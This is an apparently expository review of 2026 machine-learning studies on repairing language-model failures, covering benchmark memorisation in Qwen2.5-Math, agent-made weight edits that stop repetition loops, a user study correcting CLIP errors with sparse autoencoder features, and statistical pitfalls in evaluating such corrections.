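
In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could often complete a MATH-500 question and answer it when given only part of the question. This suggests that the model had seen the benchmark before. Its accuracy rose even after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. The researchers swapped activations between the original and trained models and traced much of this increase to the feed-forward parts of layers 18 to 20.

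Scaling the activations of ten selected neurons in a layer had the largest effect on leaked benchmarks at layer 18. Strengthening the neurons there raised accuracy by 4.4 points, and weakening them lowered it by 3.8. The same treatment had no systematic effect on LiveMathBench, a benchmark without leaked questions.

The researchers used the correct answers to choose the neurons, favouring those that promoted the tokens in the answer, so the rise of 4.4 points is not a held-out gain. They could not choose neurons this way for a question whose answer they did not know. The lack of an effect on LiveMathBench is also weak evidence, because their later test on that benchmark used only 100 questions, so four answers would change the score by four points.

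The way the researchers selected questions also complicates the results. They treated a question as leaked if the original model got it wrong and the trained model got it right. In a later experiment, the original model answered 78% of the leaked MATH-500 questions correctly. Yan and colleagues attribute this to memorisation that predated the reinforcement learning. But if the model's answers varied from run to run, it would have got some of these questions right on a second try.

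A final experiment weakened neurons only when a probe at layer 19 indicated that the model was relying on memory. The probe flagged 79 of 128 questions the model had learned to answer during reinforcement learning, and weakening the neurons made 19 of the 128 answers wrong. The probe flagged no questions in LiveMathBench or the 2025 AIME, so accuracy there could not change. The method works better for finding suspicious answers than for correcting them, because it lowers the score by design.

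Memorisation may also affect other results in this field. Yan and colleagues found weaker signs of it in Qwen3-8B and none in Llama-3.1-8B, the two models that Liu and colleagues repaired with RESCUE. The changes in the models' MATH-500 scores after repair were small enough to be due to chance, but new questions would test such repairs better.

### Answers that never end

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that an AI agent had greatly improved a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by changing only 0.016% of its weights. The agent could read the weights and run the model on practice problems, but it did not use gradients. When Yang and colleagues applied the same edit, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.6% to 51.7%.

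The unedited model seldom made mathematical mistakes. When it finished an answer, it was right 98.6% of the time, but in 93% of its attempts it repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. The agent had found a direction in the activations associated with repetition. In each of two layers, it changed the output vectors $w$ of 64 neurons to

$$w' = w - 6\,u\,(u\cdot w),$$

where $u$ is the direction, with length 1. Multiplying both sides by $u$ gives $u\cdot w' = -5\,(u\cdot w)$. The edit therefore did more than remove the neurons' effect along this direction: it reversed the effect and made it five times as strong.

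Turning off the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, raised accuracy to 48.6% without changing any weights. This recovered 93% of the edited model's gain. Taking the most common of four short answers, also with thinking off, raised accuracy to 56.1% and used fewer tokens than the edited model used for one answer.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the edit enabled the model to solve new problems. Of the 101 problems that the unedited model had repeatedly failed, the edited model solved 36, with 32 attempts at each. The unedited model solved 24 when the researchers ran it again, but the difference disappeared when they compared equal numbers of finished answers. With thinking turned off, the unedited model solved 55, also with 32 attempts at each.

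The repair carried over to new inputs where the model had the same fault. The agent had practised on other problems, so the rise on MATH-500 was a held-out gain, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 13.7% to 67.6%. On a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions it rose from 40.7% to 62.4%, more than with any of the simple settings. But the edit raised accuracy on medical exam questions by only 3.5 points, while making the model's choice of tokens more random raised it by 2.0. The unedited model was right in only 48.7% of the medical answers it finished, so helping it finish more of them could not raise accuracy much.

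The changed weights are also weak evidence of where the fault was. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the same task to a different AI model, Claude Opus 5.5. Claude made its changes at the output, making the choice of tokens more random and adjusting the scores of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the thinking. These edits raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%. The added randomness alone accounted for about a third of the gain. No edit helped Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops.

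*Sparse Attention with Entropy-Triggered KV Refresh* (2026) presents a method that repairs errors caused by sparse attention, which saves computation by having a model process only part of the preceding text. Compared with an earlier version of sparse attention, the method corrected 90 answers on MATH-500 and made no correct answers wrong. In 88 of the 90 cases, the earlier version had reached the length limit. In one of these 88, it had found the right answer early but kept checking it until it reached the limit.

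In either case, a researcher who saw only that accuracy rose might conclude that the repair had improved the model's reasoning. Sorting the errors by cause before and after the repair would prevent this mistake. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) sorts 1,920 failures of AI agents this way, using eight causes that include faulty reasoning, missing knowledge and stopping at the wrong time.

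### Fixing one case at a time

Correcting one prediction is much easier than removing the fault that caused it. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a banana "zebra" because that word is written on the banana, and the score for "zebra" is 3 points higher than the score for "banana". Suppressing a feature that responds to writing lowers the "zebra" score by 4 points, and doubling a feature for bananas raises the "banana" score by 4. Either change corrects this prediction, but only the first would help with an apple that has "zebra" written on it. The first might also cause an error on a picture of a road sign, where the writing matters.

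In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine learning researchers and engineers make corrections like these to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The participants used a web tool that listed sparse autoencoder features, ranked by activation times gradient, and let them adjust each one between zero and double its normal strength. In the first task, writing on the pictures misled the model. In the second, changing a person's gender from male to female made the model predict a lower-status job.

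All eight participants corrected the predictions in both tasks, averaging 2.1 attempts in the first and 1.5 in the second. One participant fixed the first problem in four attempts without recognising what was wrong. Most suppressed features that seemed responsible for the error, but two also strengthened features for the right answer, which requires already knowing that answer.

Three participants worried that their corrections could have ripple effects, in which changing one feature alters others, and three pointed out that correcting single pictures does not show that a correction generalises. The only participant who had used such methods before said that a correction must work across different datasets. Another suggested that the tool display a global score next to each change, so that users could compare its effect on one picture with its effect on all the others.

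Labarta and colleagues did not measure how the corrections affected other pictures, so the study cannot show how often these worries were justified. The tasks were also easy, since the writing and the change of gender were plain to see. But this is one of the few studies in which people used gradient attribution to correct errors themselves, and they were not convinced that the model was fixed even though their corrections succeeded on every known case.

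### Fixing the rules before the test

Several of these problems arise because researchers can choose components, strengths and test questions after seeing some results. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) proposes a protocol that sets the rules in advance. One rule requires at least 30 right answers to check for damage. Qwen3.5-9B gave only 29, so the researchers did not try to correct it. Even if a correction broke none of those 29, the true break rate could be as high as 10% (at 95% confidence). Steering along the chosen direction had a specific effect in five of the seven models they did evaluate. In the other two, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it behaved like random noise.

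Running the model several times on each question makes the measurement more precise, but it does not replace testing more questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns against treating repeated runs as independent evidence. Suppose a correction fixes six answers and breaks two. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 29% of the time. Counting ten identical runs as separate tests raises the totals to 60 and 20, and the same calculation then gives a probability of less than 1 in 10,000, even though the extra runs add no information.

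*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which the researchers used one group of questions to choose one attention layer of a Qwen model, then fixed that choice before testing it on 250 other questions. They reworded the new questions or added irrelevant text, without selecting versions that the model got wrong or that the correction could fix. Of the 702 usable versions, 27 produced failures suitable for the test. The correction restored the right answer in 13 of them, while 108 comparable random changes restored none. This is good evidence that the choice of layer carried over to new questions, but the numbers are small. Each way of altering the questions produced failures on only six to eleven questions, fewer than the 20 that the researchers had set as their minimum for interpreting the results.
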